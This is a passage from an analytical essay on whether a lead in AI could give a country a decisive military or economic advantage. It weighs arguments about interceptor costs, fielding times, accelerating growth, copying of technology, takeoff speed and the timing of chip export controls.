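His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other side spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can always build more missiles than the defender can afford to stop. If AI reduces the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender gains the advantage. The side with the AI lead could then afford large networks of satellites to find the rival's weapons and tens of thousands of interceptors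 in space.

Pimpale expects costs to fall about tenfold, but going from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold fall. A tenfold fall would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and even that looks difficult on his figures. Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two public rocket companies, devote 28% to 48% of their spending to research and development, 21% to 22% to administration and sales, and 31% to 51% to production. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. For a tenfold fall, production would also have to become three to five times cheaper.

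Some production costs could fall a lot. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the maker spreads design and testing costs over very few units. But a country that ordered tens of thousands of interceptors would get much of that saving from volume, even without AI. Pimpale shows that the cost of disarming a rival could fall substantially, but doesn't show that it would fall far enough.

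These systems would also be hard to hide. In his longer analysis, Pimpale describes a constellation of about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. A rival that saw it going up could build more missiles or develop other ways to deliver warheads. He argues that the side with better AI could still improve its systems faster than the rival could adapt. That may be true of complicated countermeasures, but it is less convincing for simple ones such as nets and decoys.

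### How large the gap would have to be

In practice, the leader's rival would have advanced AI only somewhat worse than the leader's, rather than roughly today's technology, as assumed so far. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this makes a decisive advantage much less likely.

One thought experiment divides AI progress into numbered capability levels. Progress may be continuous enough that AI at level 30 would give little advantage over a rival at level 29, even though it might overwhelm a country at level 15 and would certainly overwhelm one with only today's AI. To gain a decisive advantage, the leader would then have to reach level 30 while its rival is still far behind. Supporters of racing seem to assume instead that AI at some level gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone with weaker AI, including a rival just one level behind.

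Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say how big a level is. If each level were a doubling of effective compute, 15 levels would be a gap of about 33,000-fold, or four and a half years of progress at tenfold annual growth. At that pace, an eight-month lead would be just over two levels. Near the end of a steep intelligence explosion, the same lead might briefly give the leader 81 times as much effective compute, or about six levels.

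They doubt that anyone could open a very large gap. More compute and data bring diminishing returns, so it takes more resources to advance the frontier than to catch up with it, and a follower can also distil the leader's models. A state could also steal them. On a five-level scale of security against hackers, AI companies generally reach level two or three, and they have no quick way to reach level four or five, where they could resist the most capable states. A rival that saw the gap growing might also resort to sabotage. Even a large gap might not matter at first, because military strength depends heavily on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and better AI doesn't produce these immediately.

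An intelligence explosion could carry the leader through many levels before a rival caught up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply mainly that a decisive advantage requires someone to keep control of the AI, and that a rapid explosion makes losing control more likely. That is a good reason to fear an explosion, but a leader that kept control would still be many levels ahead. Their point about theft is a better reply, because a rival that stole the model partway through could start from the leader's level, although it would need enough chips to continue at the same speed.

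They express their conclusion as a simple game between two countries. If neither races, each gets a payoff of 3. Because of their doubts about decisive advantage, they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. If both race, each gets 1, and a country that holds back while its rival races gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. With these payoffs, though, a country that races does at least as well as one that holds back, whatever its rival does. Their case against racing therefore also depends on the claim, which they defend separately, that holding back makes the rival less likely to race.

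### Fielding time and lead time

A country with better AI still has to turn it into weapons, which means designing, testing and producing them and training soldiers to use them. Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead to disarm a rival, and he puts the current American lead at about seven months. If the lead stayed that short, China would have comparable AI at least 17 months before the weapons were ready.

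Comparable AI doesn't protect the follower until it has built something with it. Suppose the leader gets a new model in month 0 and needs F months to field a weapon. The follower starts work on a countermeasure in month S and needs C months to finish it. The leader then has an advantage for

S + C − F months

If the follower can't start until it has comparable AI, S is the length of the lead. The table uses a lead of eight months.

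| Leader fields the weapon in | Follower starts its countermeasure | Countermeasure takes | Leader's advantage lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | Month 8, with comparable AI | 24 months | 8 months |
| 24 months | Month 8, with comparable AI | 12 months | No time |
| 24 months | Month 0, with existing technology | 24 months | No time |
| 6 months | Month 8, with comparable AI | 6 months | 8 months |
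| 6 months | Month 0, with existing technology | 12 months | 6 months |

If the leader is eight months ahead and its weapon takes two years to build, the follower can avoid any period of weakness by fielding a countermeasure within 16 months of getting comparable AI. If the follower can use existing technology and start when the leader does, it has the full two years. Many defences against a disarming attack can be built this way. An eight-month lead therefore looks too short to overcome a nuclear rival if weapons take years to build.

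Faster production could reverse this conclusion. If AI let the leader field a weapon in six months, a rival that needed a year to disperse its launchers and build decoys would be exposed for six months. A faster takeoff alone would give the leader better designs, but they would be of little use until factories could build them. A lead has the most military value when AI research and production both speed up but the rival's government responds no faster than before.

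Weapons made entirely of software are the other main exception, because a leader could field them almost at once. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligent systems might be enough on their own, even before they are widely deployed, if they could shut down an enemy's military by hacking. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a rival might not notice if the United States got much better at analysing intelligence it already collects, and would then have no reason to move its weapons. But software alone would leave the leader with the satellites, submarines and interceptors it had before, which are too few for a reliable disarming attack. The leader might also need months to test the new system and persuade the president to trust it.

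The calculation also assumes that the lead stays at eight months. If the leader accelerated and prevented copying, the follower might need 20 months to catch up. Even a countermeasure that took a year would then arrive eight months after a weapon that took two years.

### What a lead could still do

An AI lead could be very useful in wars that don't threaten a nuclear power's survival. Fearon compares it to Azerbaijan's early use of drones, which helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI will favour defenders once both sides have it, because attackers must cross open ground where improved sensors can find them. Even a lead of a few months could therefore matter in a war over Taiwan, although it wouldn't let China or the United States conquer the other.

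Fear of a disarming attack could also make nuclear war more likely, whether or not such an attack would work. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect that a country worried about its missiles might build more warheads, give junior officers more authority to launch, or require fewer steps before retaliating. Each of these makes an accidental launch more likely. Horowitz (2026) expects that nuclear powers are less likely to use AI in ways that could make a crisis escalate at machine speed when they are more confident in their ability to retaliate. The United States might therefore be safer if China remained confident in its deterrent, which is hard to reconcile with seeking as large a lead as possible.

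The same obstacles would protect the United States if China took the lead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that Washington prepare for that possibility by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter AI-enabled forces, whoever is ahead. Falling eight months behind would be serious but probably not fatal for a country with a secure deterrent.

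Fearon suspects that the most important military effects of AGI may come from using it to make a country's defence industry far more productive than anyone else's. That would take longer than a cyber attack, and he doubts it would be enough to coerce even North Korea. But it would depend less on a single gamble with nuclear weapons.

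## Whether a leading country could outgrow the rest

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson says he thinks the country leading in AI could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norms. But he thinks this would require a large and well-coordinated effort to stop other countries from copying its technology. He calls the essay speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

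### Growth that speeds up with size

Under exponential growth, output rises by the same percentage every year. If one bloc produces 60 units and another produces 40, and both grow at 3% a year, the larger one will still produce 60% of the total after a century.

Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do both cognitive and physical work. Today a country can use its output to build more machines, but it can't build more workers. With AGI and capable robots it could, so more output would pay for more labour, which would produce more output. The simplest version of this idea makes a bloc's growth rate proportional to its output, which gives

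Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

Here Y0 is output at the start, t is time in years, and k is the growth rate that each unit of output adds. If k is 1/1200 per year, the bloc with 60 units starts out growing at 5% a year and the bloc with 40 units at 3.3%.

| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share | Larger bloc's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 5% |
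| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% | 10% |
| 15 | 240 | 80 | 75% | 20% |
| 19 | 1,200 | 109 | 92% | 100% |

The smaller bloc falls behind even though its output nearly triples in 19 years. It follows the same growth curve as the larger bloc, ten years later. That lag doesn't matter much at 5% growth, but by year 19 the larger bloc needs only six months to double its output.

This curve becomes infinite in year 20, and the similar curve for accelerating AI research also eventually becomes infinite. If growth instead stopped at 1,200 units because technology had reached its limits, the smaller bloc would catch up in year 29.

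### Trade and foreign suppliers

The formula treats each bloc as a closed economy, but when countries trade, their growth depends on their combined output. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading while everyone else continued, the others would form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

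An AI lead might take the United States past half of world output. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would go from a third of the rest of the world's output to eight thirds, or about 73% of the total. The comparison is loose, since Britain's rise took 400 years and still left it far short of half.

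The United States could also reach half of world output by joining with its allies. On Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5%, and they would lose their majority if Canada left. With the same k, a bloc with 50.5% would be only about six months ahead of the rest, and it wouldn't reach a 92% share until its output was doubling every nine days. Davidson thinks output might eventually double in weeks, which is slower than that, so the bloc would probably need another advantage.

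A majority of world output also wouldn't make the bloc self-sufficient. Chipmaking depends on specialised firms in many countries, such as the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest chip patterns. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would keep that share, and if its output doubled every year, it would return to its earlier level in about 19 months. It could also reduce its dependence gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

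This reply assumes that both sides lose equally. If the larger bloc's output fell from 60 to 20 while the smaller bloc's fell from 40 to 20, the larger bloc would lose its whole advantage. Davidson himself later argued that ASML would have a strong bargaining position, because it could wait six months and deal with the next country to develop comparable AI.

### Copying and its limits

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection to the idea that a leading country could outgrow the rest. A leader has to discover new technology, while followers can copy it. Copying helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States for decades, and it already limits the American lead in AI models. Physical products would be even harder to protect, because a rival only needs to buy a few robots and take them apart.

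The leader's own companies would spread the technology too. Suppose American AI can design excellent robots, but most of the world's factories and workers are abroad. An American company could earn a lot by having its AI direct workers in German factories. Those factories would then build robots, which would build more robots in Germany. If several American companies competed for this business, the German factory owners might keep most of the profit.

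Each such deal benefits both companies, but it also teaches Germany how to make the technology. For the United States to outgrow the world, its government would have to block many profitable sales, and Chinese AI companies might then take the customers. The government would also have to shut out friendly democracies and make Americans poorer in the short run. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power might do this, or a bloc of democracies might do it to authoritarian countries. The bloc's effort seems much more likely to begin openly, since export controls already restrict what China can buy.

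The last objection is that the winning group could later split in the same way. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this might refuse to join the group. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold the group together, that its members might use AI to make binding commitments, or that they might just take the risk. This is less of a problem for a single country because its government can stop a faction from breaking away.

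The worry is serious for the allied bloc, though, because the United States would produce almost exactly half of the bloc's output. Its allies would be helping to create a world in which the United States might soon outgrow them.

### Making a temporary lead permanent

Even a successful leader might lose its advantage once technology stopped improving and other countries caught up. Davidson suggests that it could prevent this by claiming resources in space, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If countries divided the rest in proportion to their output when it became possible to collect it, a leader with 90% of world output would take 90% of that energy and might keep its share permanently. It could increase its share only if the first country to arrive could take nearly everything, a possibility Davidson leaves open.

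A country with a very large economy might not be able to dominate a nuclear power. In the worked example, the larger bloc's output in year 19 is 11 times the smaller one's, a smaller gap than the one between the American and Russian economies today. When Winter-Levy raised the problem, Davidson agreed that he had overlooked nuclear deterrence. A country that far ahead might eventually develop the means to disarm its rivals, but the rivals would have years of warning.

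### Six months at the speed of AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the very fast takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, thinks Davidson overestimates how much others could copy from the leader. In the discussion under the essay, he argued that people leak secrets, study products and retool factories at human speed. If the leader's technology advances 100 times as fast as normal, a copy that takes human engineers a year to make will be 100 years of normal progress out of date. Spies would also learn less, because few humans would understand research done by AI systems.

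Davidson asked why AI would speed up inventing more than copying if both the leader and the follower have it. The answer depends on how good the follower's AI is. In *AI 2027*, when algorithms are improving at 100 times the normal speed, the AI of a project six months behind still hasn't matched the best human researchers. Davidson estimated that the leader would have about a million times as much effective compute, which might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers who also think four times as fast and are much smarter. He conceded that Germany might be unable to keep up if it had to rely on Chinese AI that was six months behind.

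Software progress must eventually level off, and the follower would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If factories and robots take many more years to multiply, Davidson expects the follower to have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects this industrial expansion to overlap with the software explosion, so the leader would already have more than half of the world's useful physical capital by the time the follower's AI catches up. He thinks even Israel could outgrow the world with a six-month lead, if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

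The disagreement is mostly about how fast factories and robots can reproduce. Suppose a leader starts with 25% of the world's physical capital and has six months in which only its own stock grows. If the stock takes a year to double, the leader's share rises to 32%. If it takes three months, the share rises to 57%. The leader would reach half if its stock doubled every 3.8 months. A country that starts with 1% would need its stock to double about every four weeks to reach half in the same time.

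Davidson argues that once the leading country and the rest of the world have similar AI, whichever side has more than half of the world's physical capital will then build more, learn more from building it, and so improve its technology faster.

He had estimated that physical capital would double about once a year just after AGI, whereas countries have recently taken about 30 years to double their output. He later decided to start instead from the more capable AI that exists after a software explosion, which could make capital double faster. He still thought it hard to know whether doubling times would fall below three months soon enough. A six-month lead therefore looks too short for a country with a quarter of the world's capital to outgrow the rest, unless industry speeds up nearly as much as software.

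The same arithmetic applies to a company. Davidson imagines one that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion. Its capital would have to double every month, which would give it $512 trillion. A company would find it easier than a country to avoid sales that help its rivals, but Davidson would still bet against it overtaking the rest of the world.

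### What economists expect

The White House Council of Economic Advisers asks in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) whether AI will widen the gap between countries as the Industrial Revolution did, when industrialising economies pulled away from the rest. More recently, though, many poorer countries have been growing faster than rich ones. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) cites economic research on both trends.

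The White House paper collects estimates of how much AI could raise output, ranging from about 1% to 45%. Most of these are total gains over about a decade, and even a 45% gain over ten years would add less than four percentage points to annual growth. The paper mentions a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which AI does all human work and the economy grows by 45% a year, but it excludes AGI from its scope, and that is the one case that matters for Davidson's argument.

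AI chips are much more geographically concentrated than their use. The United States had about 74% of AI computing capacity in May 2025, in a dataset that covers only part of the world's total, but it accounted for only 19% of ChatGPT's traffic. The best Israeli model was just 11 months behind the American frontier. The Council of Economic Advisers describes a policy of "establishing global dominance through technology exports". That policy could make American companies very rich, but Davidson's route to dominance would require the US government to block many of those exports.

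Most economists don't expect growth to accelerate enough for a leading country to outgrow the rest. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI experts and skilled forecasters for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, and the median respondent in each group predicted American growth of 2.5% a year. Economists predicted only 3.5% in 2050 even if AI surpassed humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. If the United States grew at 3.5% while the rest of the world grew at 2.5%, its share of world output would rise from 25% to about 30% by 2050.

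The economists gave that rapid scenario a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 under it was 1% to 7%. They pointed out that power plants and data centres take years to build, that businesses adopt new technology slowly, and that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. AI has advanced a great deal since the survey closed in February 2026, but the 3.5% forecast already assumes very capable AI. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about what such AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive.

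In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way and that standard growth theory allows an economic explosion. They still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. It would require automation across the whole economy, including research. People would also have to keep spending most of their money on automated goods, someone would have to buy the extra output, and cyber attacks would have to leave enough of it intact. They think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline, and they have bet that American output per person won't grow by 15% in any year through 2033.

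Other forecasts are far higher. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) found predictions that AI would add from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade. The economists' reasons for doubting explosive growth seem strongest for the next ten years, when people and existing factories will still do much of the work, and weaker for a later economy in which robots build most of the robots.

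Economists also tend to expect the gains to spread. In a Financial Times survey of 94 economists, 54% thought that many or nearly all G20 economies would benefit significantly from AI over the next decade (reported in 冷眸, 2026, *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美*). Companies can buy AI services without training a model or owning any chips.

### What chip controls contribute

Export controls are one way for a bloc to withhold AGI from a rival. In Davidson's formula, they would reduce the rival's k, because a country with few chips can't turn much of its output into AI workers, even if it has copied the best models.

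Lowering a rival's k could matter more than a bloc's initial size. Suppose a bloc with 40 units of output keeps the original k, while chip controls halve the k of its 60-unit rival. The smaller bloc now grows faster, at 3.3% a year against 2.5%, and by year 29 it has about 85% of the combined output. A leader therefore doesn't need half of world output if it can keep AGI from everyone else. The United States, starting with a quarter of world output, would have to cut the other countries' k to less than a third of its own to outgrow them all without allies.

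A leading country would have to withhold more than chips. China could still take apart imported robots and copy them using its large industrial base. It could also rent AI services from abroad unless the leading country's allies refused to sell them.

The timing of an industrial explosion also matters, because China is building its own chip industry. If controls keep China short of chips for five years and the explosion begins in the third year, the United States and its allies might get far enough ahead to outgrow China. If it begins in the fifteenth year, China may have enough chips of its own to grow just as fast.

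## What a lead is worth if progress is gradual

It is easiest to disarm or outgrow a rival when change is very fast. In 2018 Christiano argued that change would be gradual enough for the rest of the world to take part in it.

Christiano argues that fairly powerful AI should arrive before extremely powerful AI, because a crude version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that the cruder AI should have almost as much impact. In the passages that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debate, he rejects the idea that growth could go from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. He expects weaker systems to have already transformed the world by the time anyone builds superintelligence.

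If he is right, the leader's rivals will be strong too. A country a few months behind will have a cruder version of the leader's AI. If that version can do nearly everything the best one can, the leader's advantage is a few months of slightly better AI, and several followers together could outweigh it.

Christiano thinks most technologies have developed gradually, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also finds that large technological jumps have been rare. Christiano took human evolution most seriously as a counterexample, because chimpanzees have brains quite like ours but almost none of our power. He replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to make scientific progress, whereas AI companies aim for usefulness at every step.

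Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, thought this reply explained the evidence away. He asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's market value, implying that none did. If AI works like that, a follower could have nearly the same technology as the leader and very little of its power. Yudkowsky also doubted that weaker AI would spread far enough to change growth rates. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval takes months.

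AI models have mostly followed Christiano's pattern so far, since labs several months behind the frontier still make models that people choose for real work. But he has become less sure that the economy will follow it. In a comment under *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Almost all of that probability was for worlds quite close to his dividing line. He put less than 10% on a leap like the sudden invention of teleportation.

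### A short lead in a faster world

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assumed gradual progress for the sake of argument and still saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive advantage. He started from Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world, so a lead of three years should be enough at 10 times the speed, and about four months at 100 times.

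By this rule, an American lead of four to eight months would be decisive only if technology advanced 45 to 90 times as fast as it did in the industrial era.

Some of his historical cases support the rule better than others. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the whole world of 1910. But its tanks and aircraft needed fuel, spare parts and imported materials that that world couldn't have supplied, and its enemies could have blockaded it. Warships support the rule better. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships made those obsolete about a decade later. Yet no navy stayed far enough ahead of the others to rule the world.

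Kokotajlo argued that any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had let it. Technology was decisive against countries that were far behind, but great powers with similar technology kept one another in check. An AI lead might similarly give the United States enormous power over most countries but much less over China.

A project can get ahead by keeping its innovations secret and using the ones its rivals publish, even if it produces fewer than the rest of the world combined. Suppose the leading lab finds ten ideas a year and each of its nine rivals finds nine. If the rivals publish everything and the leader publishes nothing, the leader has 91 new ideas after a year and each rival has 81. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" like this once AI started to speed up research, and to rely on money from investors or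 the government.

He also expected leaks to speed up much less than research, because spies and employees would still work at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial technology secret, but it was trying to guard an entire economy for decades.

Copying a model can be much easier than copying a bomb. A country that steals a bomb design still has to build the bomb, whereas a thief who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only chips to run it. Distillation requires only access to the model's outputs, so secrecy would work best for models that a lab uses only internally.

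In Kokotajlo's scenario, leaks and sales halve the leader's one-year lead. He thought the remaining six months could be worth 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. That requires progress 30 to 300 times as fast as in the industrial era, three times his starting range of 10 to 100. At his starting range, six months would be worth 5 to 50 years.

### The mistake in the argument

Kokotajlo later found a bigger problem. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time, and he wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his "original argument was wrong."

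He compared two labs to identical cars on a motorway ramp. If one enters three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same is true of labs if they all keep their ideas secret. In practice, most of a lab's progress might come from public discoveries, which act like a wind pushing both cars. The distance then grows only a little while the cars go much faster, so the second car ends up less than three seconds behind.

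Suppose a leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the lead is one year. If public research speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and can match the leader's 100 in about five weeks. The leader would then need 1,000 secret ideas to keep a one-year lead. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff might be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

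Part of Kokotajlo's argument still holds after the correction. A lead of fixed length becomes more valuable as progress speeds up, but the speed-up also tends to shorten the lead. In the example, the leader is still 100 ideas ahead, so it has gained nothing from the faster pace. A leader benefits only if it produces much of the progress itself and keeps it private. He thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably meet these conditions.

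A country could meet this condition more easily than a company could. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and "eventually be able to win a war handily", though he doubted that a company could. American labs have produced most of the recent advances in AI, so the United States could keep a large share of progress private if its labs stopped publishing and guarded their models well. A compute lead would help by letting those labs make more discoveries, unless rivals learned of them within weeks.

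### What extra chips are still good for

If AI progress is steady, a lead of a few months adds little to a country's output. Suppose AI adds two percentage points to annual growth in two countries, and one gets each improvement seven months before the other. The leader's output is then about 1.2% higher than it would be without the lead. If AI adds five points, the difference is about 3%.

The number of AI workers could matter more. If two economies of equal size have equally good models but one has ten times as many chips, it can run ten times as many AI workers. If those workers add 10% to its output and the other economy's add 1%, it ends up about 9% bigger. The real difference would probably be smaller, because a country with few AI workers would give them the most valuable jobs. But the difference would last as long as the chip shortage, even if the models stayed equal.

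Gradual progress also gives a company time for the cycle Heim described, in which serving more customers pays for more chips. A company could go through this cycle several times over ten years, whereas in an intelligence explosion lasting a few months, the race might be over before the new chips arrived.

Extra experiments are useful too, but a rival may copy each discovery within months, so the leader has to keep making discoveries to stay ahead. It can also use its AI to improve chip design, compilers (the programs that translate code into machine instructions) and data-centre cooling, so that the same money buys more computation.

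The policy researcher David Manheim objects that the gains from AI go mainly to whoever uses it, wherever the chips are. If Chinese factories were allowed to use American AI agents while American regulators kept AI out of psychotherapy, Chinese factory owners would benefit from automation and Americans would miss out on cheaper mental health care. By this reasoning, a country that wants to gain from AI should worry more about rules that prevent its use than about where data centres are.

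Use and ownership are harder to separate than this suggests. American companies restrict Chinese access to their models, and the US government can limit how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, as its November rule does. Chinese businesses therefore rely heavily on Chinese models, which run on a much smaller supply of chips. After a discussion with Erich Grunewald, who has researched export controls, Manheim accepted that renting chips was a worse substitute for owning them than he had assumed.

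### If the economy is the bottleneck

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They distinguish between the invention of better AI methods, the development of products, and the slow spread of those products through the economy. They expect transformative effects to take decades, even if progress in methods speeds up without limit.

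The main precedent cited for gradual progress is electricity. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electricity's benefits hardly showed in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little by replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and reorganised the work. AI's early spread also looks slower when measured by hours of use instead of number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

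Feedback from the real world can also be slow. An AI system can teach itself chess in hours by playing millions of games against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to make them safe before letting them drive enough to learn more.

Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that countries differ greatly in how well they spread new technology through their economies, and that this strongly affects their power. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would have no immediate implications for businesses or governments. CNAS (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, says that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would first have to use it to gain wealth and power.

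These arguments are strong for hospitals and factories but weaker for AI research, where a lab can use a new model the day it finishes training. In 2025, AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest to Narayanan and Kapoor, but a year later Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. They explicitly left military AI out of their analysis, so their essay doesn't show what a lead is worth in war.

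Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, makes another exception for attackers, who don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before using it to cause harm. A lead of a few months in hacking could therefore be valuable even if the same lead in accounting software were not. They call chip controls "a modest intervention" but doubt that they can keep dangerous abilities from spreading, because rival states can match the frontier within months.

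In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that governments give up safety rules for speed because they wrongly assume that a temporary lead will become permanent. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On a widely used test of general knowledge, it fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted almost twelve times as much private AI investment in 2024.

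Abiri's explanation is that knowledge spreads and costs fall steeply. By his figures, the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability fell 280-fold in just under two years. About two-thirds of the foundation models released in 2023 were open, and 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied in China as undergraduates.

Abiri's figures show that followers can quickly match last year's frontier, but not that the frontier stops moving. Scores on an old test converge once both sides' models get nearly everything right. The Chinese lag averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025 and was still roughly four to eight months in 2026. A country can stay six months ahead for a decade, even if it has each new ability to itself for only six months. Abiri is right that six months of exclusive use is too little to justify permanently weaker safety rules, but a government can limit a rival's access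 to chips without weakening those rules.

A RAND report on AGI and economic power contrasts two views of the longer run. In the first, AGI spreads like earlier technologies, so rivals eventually catch up and the main uncertainty is how soon. In the second, AGI may differ from those technologies in ways that let a leader entrench itself permanently. Davidson's idea of outgrowing the world fits the second view, and it depends on blocking the diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

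### The fast follower's bet

Fast-following means imitating a leader quickly instead of trying to reach each advance first. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the disagreement over whether this will stay easy or become slower and more expensive as AI advances. China's reported strategy relies on it staying easy, so that China can keep its models close to the American ones and try to win by using AI in its enormous manufacturing sector.

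An Asia Times opinion piece describes Beijing as prioritizing rapid AI deployment in factories, logistics, city management and education. China already leads in the adoption of industrial robots. The Wire China carries a similar argument that the country isn't currently racing towards AGI. The CNAS report is more cautious and describes Chinese policy as a messy mix. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it isn't the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley.

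The strategy makes sense if businesses adopt AI slowly. Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind, and Chinese factories take 24 months to start using a new ability while American factories take 36. The Chinese factories then start using each ability 31 months after American models first have it, five months before the American factories do. But if adoption is faster, and Chinese factories need only four months while American factories need six, the Chinese factories start five months later.

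China could therefore build each new model later than the United States and still have the more productive factories. Following behind would be dangerous in an intelligence explosion, because the leader could immediately use its newest model to improve AI. The strategy also depends on Chinese labs being able to keep following, which would be much harder if American labs kept their best models internal, because Chinese labs could no longer distil them or study how they behave.

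Deploying existing AI helps China's economy whether or not progress is gradual, and Beijing can move more chips and money into frontier research if AGI starts to look close. But chips take time to make and install, so a government that waits for clear evidence of an intelligence explosion may act too late.

### When chip policy takes effect

The same delay limits what the leader can do. Manheim argues that a takeoff in the next couple of years would run on chips that companies have already installed or ordered, so building new plants could not change who has them. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and started production there about five years later. Even in Taiwan, where TSMC can build faster, a plant takes two or three years.

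Grunewald replied that controls on finished chips work much sooner than new plants do. A Chinese company that can't buy a chip this year doesn't have it in its data centre next year. Controls on chipmaking equipment take longer because they limit the chips that a rival can make in future. His estimates, together with the construction times above, give roughly these delays:

| Policy | Time until it affects AI models |
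|---|---|
| Restrict sales of finished chips | 1 to 2 years |
| Restrict sales of chipmaking equipment | About 5 years |
| Build a new chip plant | 3 to 7 years |

Only the first policy could still make much difference if takeoff happens in 2028, but all three could if it happens in 2033. After this exchange, Manheim came to accept that export controls probably matter, but he still doubted the value of policies to move chip production.

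Very long timelines also weaken the case for controls, because China has time to build its own industry. Manheim expects Chinese investment to overwhelm Western production if takeoff comes after 2035. Grunewald is less impressed by the spending, citing a forecast that China would spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, compared with about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together. That is still a lot for one country, particularly one that can't buy the best machines.

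### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics think export controls will make China independent of American chips sooner. When Chinese companies can't rely on American suppliers, they have a reason to buy worse chips from Huawei, and Huawei can spend the revenue on making better ones. Abiri reports that Chinese firms responded to the controls by stockpiling chips, renting computing power abroad and speeding up their own innovation. He also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which the affected firms spent more on research and filed more patents.

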